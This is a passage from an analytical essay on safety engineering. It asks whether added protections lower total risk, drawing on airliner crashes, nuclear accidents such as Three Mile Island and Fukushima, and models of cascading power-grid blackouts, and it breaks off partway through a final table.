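Downer attributes jets' reliability to long service. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of what they learn from one model still applies to the next. The fleet also flies enough to expose hidden faults. Investigators identify these previously unlisted risks, and engineers fix them. People died before engineers learned some of these lessons, including some about the protections themselves.

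### The locked cockpit door

After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that intruders could not force open. On the Airbus A320, crew members outside can enter an emergency code if the pilots don't respond, but anyone in the cockpit can override the code with a switch. Without the override, a hijacker could get in by forcing the code out of a flight attendant.

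On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain called out and beat on the door, but could not get back in before the A320 hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The French accident investigators, the BEA, reported in 2016 that the co-pilot had hidden a severe mental illness from the airline. Doctors who knew of it had not told the authorities.

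The door reduced the risk of hijacking but increased the risk from a pilot who wanted to crash. In November 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner had already locked out the co-pilot and crashed the plane, killing 33 people.

Regulators kept locked cockpit doors after the Germanwings crash. European authorities recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, but later let airlines drop the practice. More lasting European rules require pilots to have a psychological assessment before they start work at an airline, and require airlines to give them access to support programmes.

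The two crashes killed 183 people, compared with nearly 3,000 in the September 11 attacks. If the locked cockpit doors have lowered the chance of one more such attack by over six percentage points, they have probably prevented more deaths than they caused. They may have caused fewer than 183, because a suicidal pilot does not always need a locked door. EgyptAir 990 crashed in 1999, killing 217 people, even though the captain had returned to the cockpit and tried to recover. American investigators blamed the co-pilot's actions. But passenger screening and passengers' readiness to fight back have also made hijacking harder, so the doors' own contribution is unknown. Airbus' accident statistics don't show whether the doors have saved lives overall, because they exclude both terrorism and suicide.

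### Opposite orders over Überlingen

After a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, the U.S. Congress required airliners to carry a collision-avoidance device called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two equipped aircraft are on course to collide, their devices coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the controller's collision warning system. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions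 for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided less than a minute after the controller's first order, killing all 71 people aboard.

Both devices had worked as designed. In their 2004 report, the German investigators criticised how the industry had fitted TCAS into air traffic control. International, national and company rules were incomplete and partly contradictory about what a crew should do when a controller's instructions conflicted with those from TCAS. The controller also could not see the TCAS instructions the pilots had received.

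TCAS added a second layer of protection against collision, but it created a new danger because its orders could conflict with a controller's. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided after similar conflicting orders 17 months earlier. In 2003, ICAO changed its rules to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. Engineers later changed the software so that it can reverse its orders when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

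TCAS still does a little harm. Boeing's list of 36 jet accidents in 2025 includes two in which an airliner responded to a TCAS order and one person suffered a serious injury. That harm is small if the orders prevented collisions, but the list doesn't show whether they did.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose is high relative to the oncoming air, the engine housings produce extra lift. In some manoeuvres this made the control column easier to pull back as the aircraft approached a stall, but American rules require it to get harder. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

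The first design of MCAS acted only when it detected both a high nose angle and a strong turning force, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing then extended MCAS to slower flight, dropped the turning-force condition, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. The software now acted on a single angle sensor, although the aircraft had two.

On 29 October 2018 the sensor on Lion Air 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up more than 20 times before the crew lost control and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In their 2019 report, Indonesian investigators faulted the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same fault and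 survived by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail.

The FAA, the American regulator, then estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines 302. The crew switched off the motor but could not move the tail by hand at that speed. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed 157 people.

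The MAX had made only about 500,000 flights, so its two crashes gave it a rate of roughly four fatal accidents per million flights, similar to that of jets in 1969. Those crashes account for 31% of the 1,115 deaths aboard commercial jets that Boeing counts for 2016–2025, or about 26% if Air India 171 is added to the total.

The original MCAS almost certainly increased total risk, because the danger it removed was much smaller than the one it added. When European regulators approved the repaired aircraft in 2021, they said their flight tests had found it stable even with MCAS off.

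Boeing's updated software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can now act only once each time the nose angle becomes too high, and a pilot can always counter it by pulling on the column. Pilots must also train for the situation in a simulator. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

Like the Shuttle's foam, this was an unlisted risk that people had noticed and dismissed. A US House committee found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had judged the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The 737's decades of safe flights were not evidence that MCAS was safe,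 because the design had changed.

### Analysing control instead of failure rates

Nancy Leveson, an MIT aeronautics professor who helped write the accident report on the space shuttle Columbia (*Safety III*, 2020), has long argued that a list of component failures is the wrong basis for safety. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines keep a system within safe limits by giving orders and receiving information about the results. An accident happens when that control is inadequate, whether or not a part has broken.

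The MCAS software did what its specification required. The Lion Air crash involved a faulty sensor, but airliners are supposed to survive the failure of one sensor. This failure was deadly because the software acted on the false angle reading, and pilots who had never heard of MCAS had to work out why the nose kept dropping. Überlingen is a purer example of danger from interactions, since the devices on both aircraft worked and the danger came from combining their instructions with the controller's.

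*Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay by DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies the safety of ships and other equipment, traces many such accidents to missing or incorrect requirements. Engineers can show that every component meets its specification without discovering that the specification itself is dangerous.

Leveson's method starts with the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. Analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information each controller receives. For every order a controller can give, they ask four questions:

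- Could harm follow if the order does not come?
- Could harm follow if it does come?
- Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong sequence?
- Could it stop too soon or continue too long?

For MCAS, the order is to push the nose down. This is dangerous if the nose is not actually high, and more dangerous if MCAS repeats the order after the pilot has corrected it. Analysts would next ask how this could happen, and would find that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that the crew had not been told about it. They would then write limits on what MCAS may do, like those in the 2020 repair.

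This is easier to see after two crashes, and it doesn't prove that Leveson's method would have prevented either. A conventional analysis could also have caught the reliance on one sensor if the analysts had not assumed that the pilots would respond quickly. In practice, the two methods differ in the remedy they lead to. Halving the sensor's failure rate would have roughly halved the frequency of such crashes, while limiting the software's authority makes the same sensor fault survivable.

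*A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005), a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, extends the approach to organisations. It counts a safety measure's side effects as part of the risk that remains after the measure is introduced. Accidents caused by interactions still belong in the formula for total risk, but a list of broken parts is likely to omit them.

### Amalberti's limit

In 2001 the French safety researcher René Amalberti published *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems*, which cast doubt on the thesis for airliners. Amalberti put the limit of safety at about five disastrous accidents per 10 million uses, such as flights, and wrote that no system of people and machines had ever been safer than that. He argued that the methods that made a system safe stop working near that limit.

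The argument is that once the obvious failures are gone, the remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of small events, none of which looks dangerous alone. Incident reports then predict disasters poorly, because most incidents would never have led to one. Managers respond with more rules and reporting, which make the system rigid. Operators also need to make and correct small errors to keep a sense of where danger lies, so removing every error can leave them less able to cope with a surprise.

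Amalberti (2013), in *Navigating Safety*, restates this as a trade-off between "controlled safety", which comes from rules and standard equipment, and "managed safety", which comes from the skill of the people on the spot. More controlled safety tends to mean less managed safety. A chapter of the same book, *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, adds that the accidents that remain in a very safe system result largely from its own rigidity.

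Air France 447 fits the description. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The computers also dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. The crew, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft and did not regain control. All 228 people aboard died.

But the later accident record contradicts the predicted limit. IATA's rate was already 2.9 fatal accidents per 10 million flights for 2012–2016, and it was 1.8 for 2021–2025. These figures count every fatal accident, including many that Amalberti might not have called disastrous. A passenger's risk per boarding in 2018–2022 was about a fifth of the 1998–2007 level, the decade when he was writing.

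The record is less decisive about his explanation, because airlines may have passed the limit largely by replacing old aircraft rather than by further reducing crew errors. Fourth-generation jets made 59% of flights in 2025. Their fatal accident rate is 0.04 per million flights, compared with 0.14 for older jets, which gives an average of about 0.08. If the aircraft themselves explain the gap, replacing all the older jets would halve that average with no further change in how anyone flies. Deskilling could be real and cause fewer deaths than the new designs prevent.

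*Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) examined whether Amalberti's concerns applied to Norway's railways. The accident rate there fell by more than 80% between 1962 and 2011, with no clear sign of a limit. Incident reports did become hard to interpret, as Amalberti had predicted. Staff filed 2,722 reports in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011, when there were about 500 for every accident. Elvik and Voll could not determine whether the increase reflected growing danger, greater vigilance or more willingness to report. They also found evidence that train drivers had adapted to the backup protections behind stop signals.

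### Failed fixes within a falling total

The Überlingen, Alps and two MAX crashes killed 567 people. All four happened during the years that Barnett and Reig Torra studied, and the risk per boarding kept falling. At the 1998–2007 level of risk, about 1,850 of the nearly five billion passengers in 2025 would have died. The actual number was 387, even though 2025 was a bad year. The difference is more than twice the number killed in all four crashes.

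The airliner record is therefore consistent with the claim that risk reductions accumulate in practice. But the crashes show that not every measure that reduces a known risk also reduces the total. MCAS in its original form made flying more dangerous. TCAS and the cockpit door have probably done more good than harm, but the fall in total risk can't prove this for either, because many other improvements happened at the same time.

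Total risk kept falling partly because airlines and regulators corrected the added protections that had caused crashes. They could do this because an airliner crash leaves tens of thousands of similar aircraft flying and investigators free to work out what went wrong. The lesson can still come too late, as it did for the passengers on the second 737 MAX to crash. Downer doubts that the makers of other dangerous technologies can learn this way, because few of them have so many nearly identical machines in service or can tolerate as many accidents.

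## Nuclear reactors: safety devices that interact, and accidents that are rare but large

Reactor operators have far fewer accidents to learn from than airlines do. The world had about 390 working power reactors in 2014, many unlike one another, and a single bad accident can cost more than $100 billion. Designers therefore add protections before anything has gone wrong and calculate how often the protections will fail. Some protections have interfered with the reactor or with each other, and a single event has sometimes disabled several at once.

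A power reactor splits uranium atoms to produce heat, and a coolant carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full output. This heat can melt the fuel if the coolant stops flowing or drains away.

### Fermi 1

The Enrico Fermi 1 plant in Michigan used liquid sodium as its coolant, which entered a chamber at the bottom of the reactor vessel and flowed up through the fuel. The designers worried that if the flow stopped completely, melted fuel would drop into this chamber and collect in a mass large enough to restart the chain reaction. According to *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, the designers installed a cone to spread the fuel out. Six triangular plates of zirconium,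 which has a high melting point, protected the cone. The nuclear engineer Touran (2022) dates the plates to 1959, four years before the reactor first ran.

In June and August 1966, workers measured abnormally high temperatures in the sodium leaving some of the fuel assemblies. The operators rearranged assemblies to investigate and raised the power again on 5 October. At about 30% of full power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down. Something had blocked 97% of the coolant flow to two assemblies, which had partly melted.

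In March 1968 workers pulled a bent zirconium plate out through a coolant pipe. That November they drained the sodium, looked inside with a borescope and found that a second plate had come loose. They then melted the screw heads on the other four plates to remove them too. Costello (1969), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, judged the second plate the likelier cause of the blockage because more of its surface was flat. Press reports instead blamed a beer can left behind by builders.

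The owners restarted the reactor without the plates. Engineers had concluded by then that a complete loss of coolant flow was impossible, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. If they were right, the plates had removed no risk and had added a new one. Like the original MCAS software on the 737 MAX, the plates raised the total risk, although this time nobody was hurt.

### Three Mile Island

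The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, used water under high pressure as its coolant. A tank called the pressurizer, about half full of water with steam above it, kept the pressure high enough to stop the water from boiling. The operators had no gauge that showed how much water covered the fuel, so they relied on the water level in the pressurizer. They were trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then struggle to control the pressure and might damage the system.

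The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed the accident. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the compressed-air system that controlled some valves. The same kind of leak had occurred at least twice before. The accident then developed as follows:

1. The reactor's coolant heated up and expanded. A relief valve opened to let out pressure, and after eight seconds the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. So far the plant was responding normally.
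2. The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed that it had closed.
3. After two minutes the falling pressure automatically started the emergency cooling pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.
4. The level in the pressurizer kept rising. Fearing that it would fill, the operators turned off one pump less than three minutes later and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute.
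5. Soon afterwards, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even as the reactor was losing coolant. The operators responded by draining off more.
6. Shortly after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators turned them off to protect them.
7. At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. But they did not turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour, and by 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the fuel's height may have stood above the water. The core was not fully under water again until about 10:30.

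More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The commission found that the accident would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. But their mistake came from their training, which stressed the danger of too much water and prepared them badly for a slow leak.

Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor, wrote a memo about a similar accident in which operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. The engineer warned that doing so in other circumstances could be very serious, but nobody sent operators new instructions before the accident happened. Regulators and designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe and assumed that if a plant could survive that, smaller leaks needed less study.

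The last layer of protection, the containment building, did hold most of the radioactive material. The commission cited one estimate of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles. The accident cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

### Perrow and the high-reliability reply

The commission called an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable", given the poor training, confusing procedures and badly designed control room. It thought people could correct those faults. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed normal accident theory, was more pessimistic. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine two properties.

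Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows quickly from another, with little slack and few chances to stop. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but its people usually have time to sort out problems. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though he accepted that they were rare.

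On this view, adding safety devices can be self-defeating, since each device adds parts and possible interactions. Better management has limits too. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but tight coupling requires strict procedures and quick obedience. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disputed this by studying organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. On a carrier, orders normally pass down the ranks, but during flight operations even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can halt a landing. The crew switches between central and local control as conditions change. These "high reliability organisations" train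 constantly, have people check one another's work and encourage staff to report their own mistakes.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support the Berkeley group's theory. But Sagan found many close calls, some of them caused by safety measures. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar base in Greenland. The bomber was patrolling there partly so that its crew could check whether the base had been destroyed if contact was lost. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

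Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow did not say how often normal accidents should happen, so a long safe record may only mean that the next one has not happened yet. The Berkeley group's supporters can say that any organisation that has an accident was not highly reliable. A better test would compare plants of the same design under different managers. If good managers have far fewer serious near misses, organisation matters a great deal. If the remaining near misses mostly involve unexpected interactions, and no manager can reduce them, Perrow is right about those. Operators could also record how many failures each new safety device prevents and how many it causes. Perrow's warning against added devices applies where the two numbers are close.

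The two reactor accidents give the Berkeley side some support. Both followed warnings (high temperatures at Fermi 1 and the engineer's memo before Three Mile Island), so they were at least partly foreseeable. But a large industry generates many warnings. To know whether managers could have picked out the important ones, researchers would have to count the similar warnings that were not followed by accidents.

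### Backups that fail together

Some of Perrow's concern about added devices can be put into numbers. Suppose a reactor has two backup generators, and each fails 1 time in 1,000 when operators need it. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or bad fuel. The chance that both fail is then

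0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.0001008

or about 1 in 10,000. The independent failures contribute less than 1% of this.

| Backups | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| One generator | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 9,900 |
| Three, with the same tenth shared by all | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, with a twentieth of failures shared | About 1 in 19,600 |
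| Two with a tenth shared, plus a third that escapes the shared cause | About 1 in 10 million |

A third identical generator barely helps, because a flood that disables the other two disables it as well. Halving the shared failures helps far more. The best option in the table is a third generator in a different place or of a different kind, provided that the shared cause doesn't disable it too.

At Three Mile Island, three emergency pumps started as designed, but closed valves on both of the lines they fed kept water from reaching the steam generators. Workers may have forgotten to reopen the valves after a test two days earlier. If so, one oversight stopped all three pumps from delivering water. An operator opened the valves after eight minutes, and the commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome beyond adding to the confusion.

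A common-cause failure had much worse results at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on the Japanese coast. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site. The generators for the first four reactors, or the electrical equipment that distributed their power, were mostly in basements near the sea. The water left all of these generators unable to supply power and disabled some of the batteries. Without enough cooling, fuel melted in three reactors.

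One air-cooled generator on higher ground beside the sixth reactor kept working, and the staff used it to save the fifth and sixth reactors. More generators in the same basements would not have helped.

This was also an unlisted risk that people had noticed and dismissed. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that a tsunami could reach almost 16 metres at the site. Managers doubted the assumptions behind the figure and asked for more study, and the plant's defences were still designed for a wave of about six metres.

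### More guards and less security

Backups made of people can fail together too, and they can also change one another's behaviour. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons:

- **Common-mode error:** Every additional guard is another person who might be working for the attackers, and one insider may be able to defeat the whole force.
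- **Social shirking:** Guards may be less alert when they expect a colleague to deal with the problem.
- **Overcompensation:** People who feel better protected may take greater risks, which is a form of behavioural adaptation.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model. A single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards would each be 0% effective.

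Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends heavily on the subtraction. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force never becomes useless. In another of Bunn's models, a lone guard is only 10% effective, and each colleague up to the tenth makes everyone 1.2 times as effective. The table works out the chance that at least one guard does the job:

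| Guards | Each added guard subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies by 0.85 | Each multiplies by 0.95 | Each multiplies by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | 99.8% | 99% |

Guards may become more effective in larger numbers. Some at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but a stronger force might stand and fight. A larger force can also have two people watch every critical task, which makes an insider less dangerous. A traitor could be disastrous in a force of five guards facing three attackers, but probably not in a force of 20.

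Bunn added some dangers to Sagan's list, including exhausted guards on longer shifts and rushed background checks, and cited evidence of both at some plants after 2001. There was no public data on how strong any of these effects were. Bunn proposed measuring them in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing security force. Insiders made adding guards backfire, while shirking made it inefficient and worsened the insider problem. Overcompensation did not make it backfire but left the force more vulnerable to insiders. The result assumes that managers hire more guards without getting better at vetting and supervising them. Ghaffarzadegan notes that a growing force also needs more capacity to do both. Sagan's argument is therefore best read as a reason to check for side effects before hiring, not as evidence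 that existing forces are too large.

### The size of nuclear losses

A count of accidents can mislead when a few of them do most of the damage. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2013), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, analysed 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009, each of which had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. They found that the larger losses follow a power law:

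P(loss ≥ S) = C / S^μ

Here C is a constant, and the tail exponent μ determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. They estimated μ at about 0.7, which means that losses above a given size are only about five times as frequent as losses above ten times that size.

This makes the average loss hard to define. Accidents costing $10 billion to $100 billion are a fifth as common as those costing $1 billion to $10 billion, but each costs about ten times as much, so they add twice as much to the expected loss. The next band, up to $1 trillion, doubles the contribution again. If losses have no upper limit, the sum grows without bound and the average is infinite. The same happens for any exponent of 1 or less. With an exponent of 1.5, each band would add only about a third as much as the one before, so the sum would converge.

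Real losses are finite, so their average always exists. But its value depends mostly on the largest possible loss, which nobody knows. The average of past losses is a poor estimate of the true average, because one new accident can cause more loss than all the earlier ones combined.

Sornette and colleagues also compared three periods. Events in the database averaged 0.55 a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 a year from then until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and slightly more than two a year afterwards. They describe the last change as a fall of roughly 70%, although these figures imply about 40%. The shape of the tail did not change significantly. They conclude that the industry had become better at preventing incidents but no better at stopping them from growing once they began.

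If accidents of every size become 40% rarer, the expected loss still falls by 40%, however heavy the tail. The cumulativeness thesis would be in doubt only if the industry had mainly prevented small accidents, or if large ones had become more common.

### Rarer accidents with a heavier tail

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, used a larger version of the database, with 174 events up to 2014, and concentrated on inflation-adjusted losses above $20 million. The annual number of such events per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped markedly after Chernobyl, and then roughly levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003, or about one event a year worldwide.

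Unlike the earlier analysis, this one found that the distribution of losses changed around 1980. The median loss fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 events.

Because losses are so unequal, preventing most accidents may reduce total risk only slightly. Suppose losses follow the later distribution and Fukushima, at about $166 billion, is the worst possible case. Preventing every accident that costs less than $1 billion would then eliminate 89% of all events but reduce total risk, measured as expected loss in dollars, by only 8%.

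Wheatley and colleagues calculate an average of about $1.5 billion per event with that cap. They give $5.5 billion for a cap ten times higher, although their formula implies about $4 billion. They think a higher cap is plausible because some reactors stand near cities such as New York and Zurich.

Whether the expected loss per reactor-year has fallen also depends on the cap. The world's reactors had run for roughly 2,000 reactor-years by 1980 and ran for about 14,000 more by the end of 2014. The database has 44 large events in the earlier period and 59 in the later one, so the rate fell to about a fifth of what it had been. If the earlier losses followed an exponential distribution, as Wheatley and colleagues describe their tail, they averaged about $400 million. The later average of $1.5 billion is nearly four times that, so the expected loss per reactor-year would have fallen by about a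 quarter. With a cap ten times higher, the expected loss would have roughly doubled.

Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety may have suppressed moderate accidents while making extreme ones larger, a pattern that researchers have also looked for in blackouts. The nuclear record is weak evidence for this because it contains only two such disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 14,000 reactor-years. Even if the rate had been constant, the chance of no such disaster in the first 2,000 reactor-years would have been about 75%. Extreme accidents may look rarer in the early record only because reactors had not yet run long enough for one to be likely.

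A separate claim is that the very worst accidents are more extreme than even a power law would suggest. Wheatley and colleagues call these "dragon-kings" and attribute them to failures that run out of control. On a scale of radioactive releases, four events cluster well above the rest: Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, a 1957 explosion at a Soviet plutonium plant. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) finds outliers in both the releases and the financial damage.

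But the cluster comes from a sample of only 15 events, including Three Mile Island. Sornette and colleagues leave that accident out of their count of large releases because its release had a negligible effect on health. The scale is a poor measure of harm because it groups Three Mile Island with Chernobyl.

### Objections to the loss data

The database comes from searches of news reports, official filings and published research, much of it in English, so it probably misses many smaller events. It combines power reactors with mines, fuel factories and transport, and it covers designs from several generations. The losses include lost electricity production, evacuation, fines and $6 million for each death. Some of these costs depend partly on how governments respond to the accident. Sornette and colleagues themselves warn that the data are not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

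Another difficulty is that the industry has changed. After Three Mile Island, operators got full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency instructions, and Fukushima has led designers towards cooling systems that work for long periods without mains power or generators. A statistical record that averages over old plants barely reflects recent improvements. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same problem whenever their customers learn from accidents, and still find stable patterns. They put the chance of another loss as large as Fukushima's within 50 years at 50%, but acknowledge "tremendous" uncertainty in such estimates.

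### The case for probabilistic risk assessment

The usual alternative is to calculate risk from the plant's design. For existing reactors cooled by ordinary water, probabilistic risk assessments typically give a chance of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, and a chance of a large early release about ten times lower. Sornette and colleagues note that the higher release figure implies about 0.1 large releases over the history of nuclear power, when two to four have happened. They also find that an older set of calculations underestimated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

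Part of the gap arises because Chernobyl was a different kind of reactor and because many assessments cover only faults that begin inside a plant during normal operation. Specialists in the method say that critics compare these limited calculations with everything that can go wrong. The calculations may be sound on their own terms, but this limited scope means that they don't estimate total risk. For example, most assessments treat each reactor separately, so they would omit a flood that strikes several at once.

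Small errors about how accidents grow can also matter a great deal. Sornette and colleagues model an accident as a series of steps. At each step it continues with probability β, and the added damage is Λ times the damage added at the step before. The tail exponent is then

μ = |ln β| / ln Λ

The calculated losses fit β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, which gives an exponent of about 2.2 and a finite average. The recorded losses fit β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, which gives an exponent of about 0.5 and an infinite average unless losses are capped. The small difference in β halves the chance that the accident stops at any given step, from 10% to 5%. The model is too simple to describe a real reactor, but it suggests that layers which stop an accident from growing, such as a containment building, can reduce total risk far more than they reduce the number of accidents.

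Probabilistic risk assessment is more useful for comparing known dangers than for estimating total risk. Engineers can use it to find a plant's weakest points, including shared causes of failure, and to decide which repair would help most. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe breaks that regulators focused on. Four years later, a small leak and a series of human errors destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island.

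## Power grids: preventing small blackouts and the risk of large ones

Severe reactor accidents are too rare to show whether preventing moderate accidents makes extreme ones worse. Power grids offer more evidence. North America had 427 recorded transmission blackouts between 1984 and 1998, about one every 13 days. Researchers have also built computer models in which measures against small blackouts make large ones more frequent. Real blackouts match these models in some ways and contradict them in others.

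### How a blackout spreads

Grid operators choose which power stations run, but they have little control over the route the power takes. It divides among the available lines according to the laws of physics, so when one line goes out of service, the others immediately pick up its share. A typical cascade develops as follows:

1. A line fails, perhaps because it has touched a tree.
2. Its power shifts to other lines, which heat up and sag.
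3. Protective relays, which are devices that disconnect ("trip") equipment in dangerous conditions, disconnect some of the overloaded lines. This pushes still more power onto the rest.
4. Voltage or frequency moves outside the range that generators can tolerate. Relays then disconnect the generators too, and whole regions lose power.

Planners normally require a grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component, a standard known as N-1. A large blackout therefore usually needs several failures close together, or one failure that sets off others.

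*A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) describes evidence from models that the risk of a cascading blackout increases sharply once the load on the grid passes a critical loading. At that loading, blackout sizes follow a power law, as the larger nuclear losses do.

### A grid that settles near its limit

Why would a grid operate near its critical loading? Carreras, Dobson, Newman and colleagues proposed that ordinary economic growth and engineering push it there. Their simulation, called OPA, repeats four steps:

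1. Demand grows slightly each day, at a rate of about 1.8% a year, with random variation from place to place.
2. The program decides how much each generator should produce and calculates the flow on every line.
3. A few lines fail at random. The program recalculates the flows, and any line at its limit may fail as well. This continues until no more lines fail. If the remaining grid cannot supply everyone, some customers lose power.
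4. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines that overloaded or failed. They also build power stations when spare generating capacity runs low.

When the simulated grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare and engineers upgrade few lines, so growing demand uses up the spare capacity. Blackouts then become frequent and lead to many upgrades, which restore it. The grid settles where upgrades add capacity as fast as demand grows, which is close to the critical loading. Physicists call this self-organised criticality. The standard illustration is a sandpile to which someone keeps adding grains. The slope steepens until avalanches carry sand away as fast as it arrives.

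### Fewer small blackouts, more large ones

The group used this simulation to test measures against blackouts. In one test, they assumed that operators could always relieve overloads when only a few lines were affected. Small blackouts became less frequent, but large ones became more frequent. Because the operators relieved these overloads, fewer lines failed and engineers made fewer upgrades, while demand kept growing. The grid therefore had less spare capacity when a disturbance was too big for the operators to handle.

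In Newman, Carreras and colleagues' *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, other measures may reduce blackouts of every size while leaving the ratio of large to small ones unchanged, which would clearly improve safety. Large blackouts increase only in some cases.

A simple example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that blackouts become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size:

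| Customers cut off in each blackout | Blackouts per decade at the start | Small blackouts halved | Small halved, large up by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
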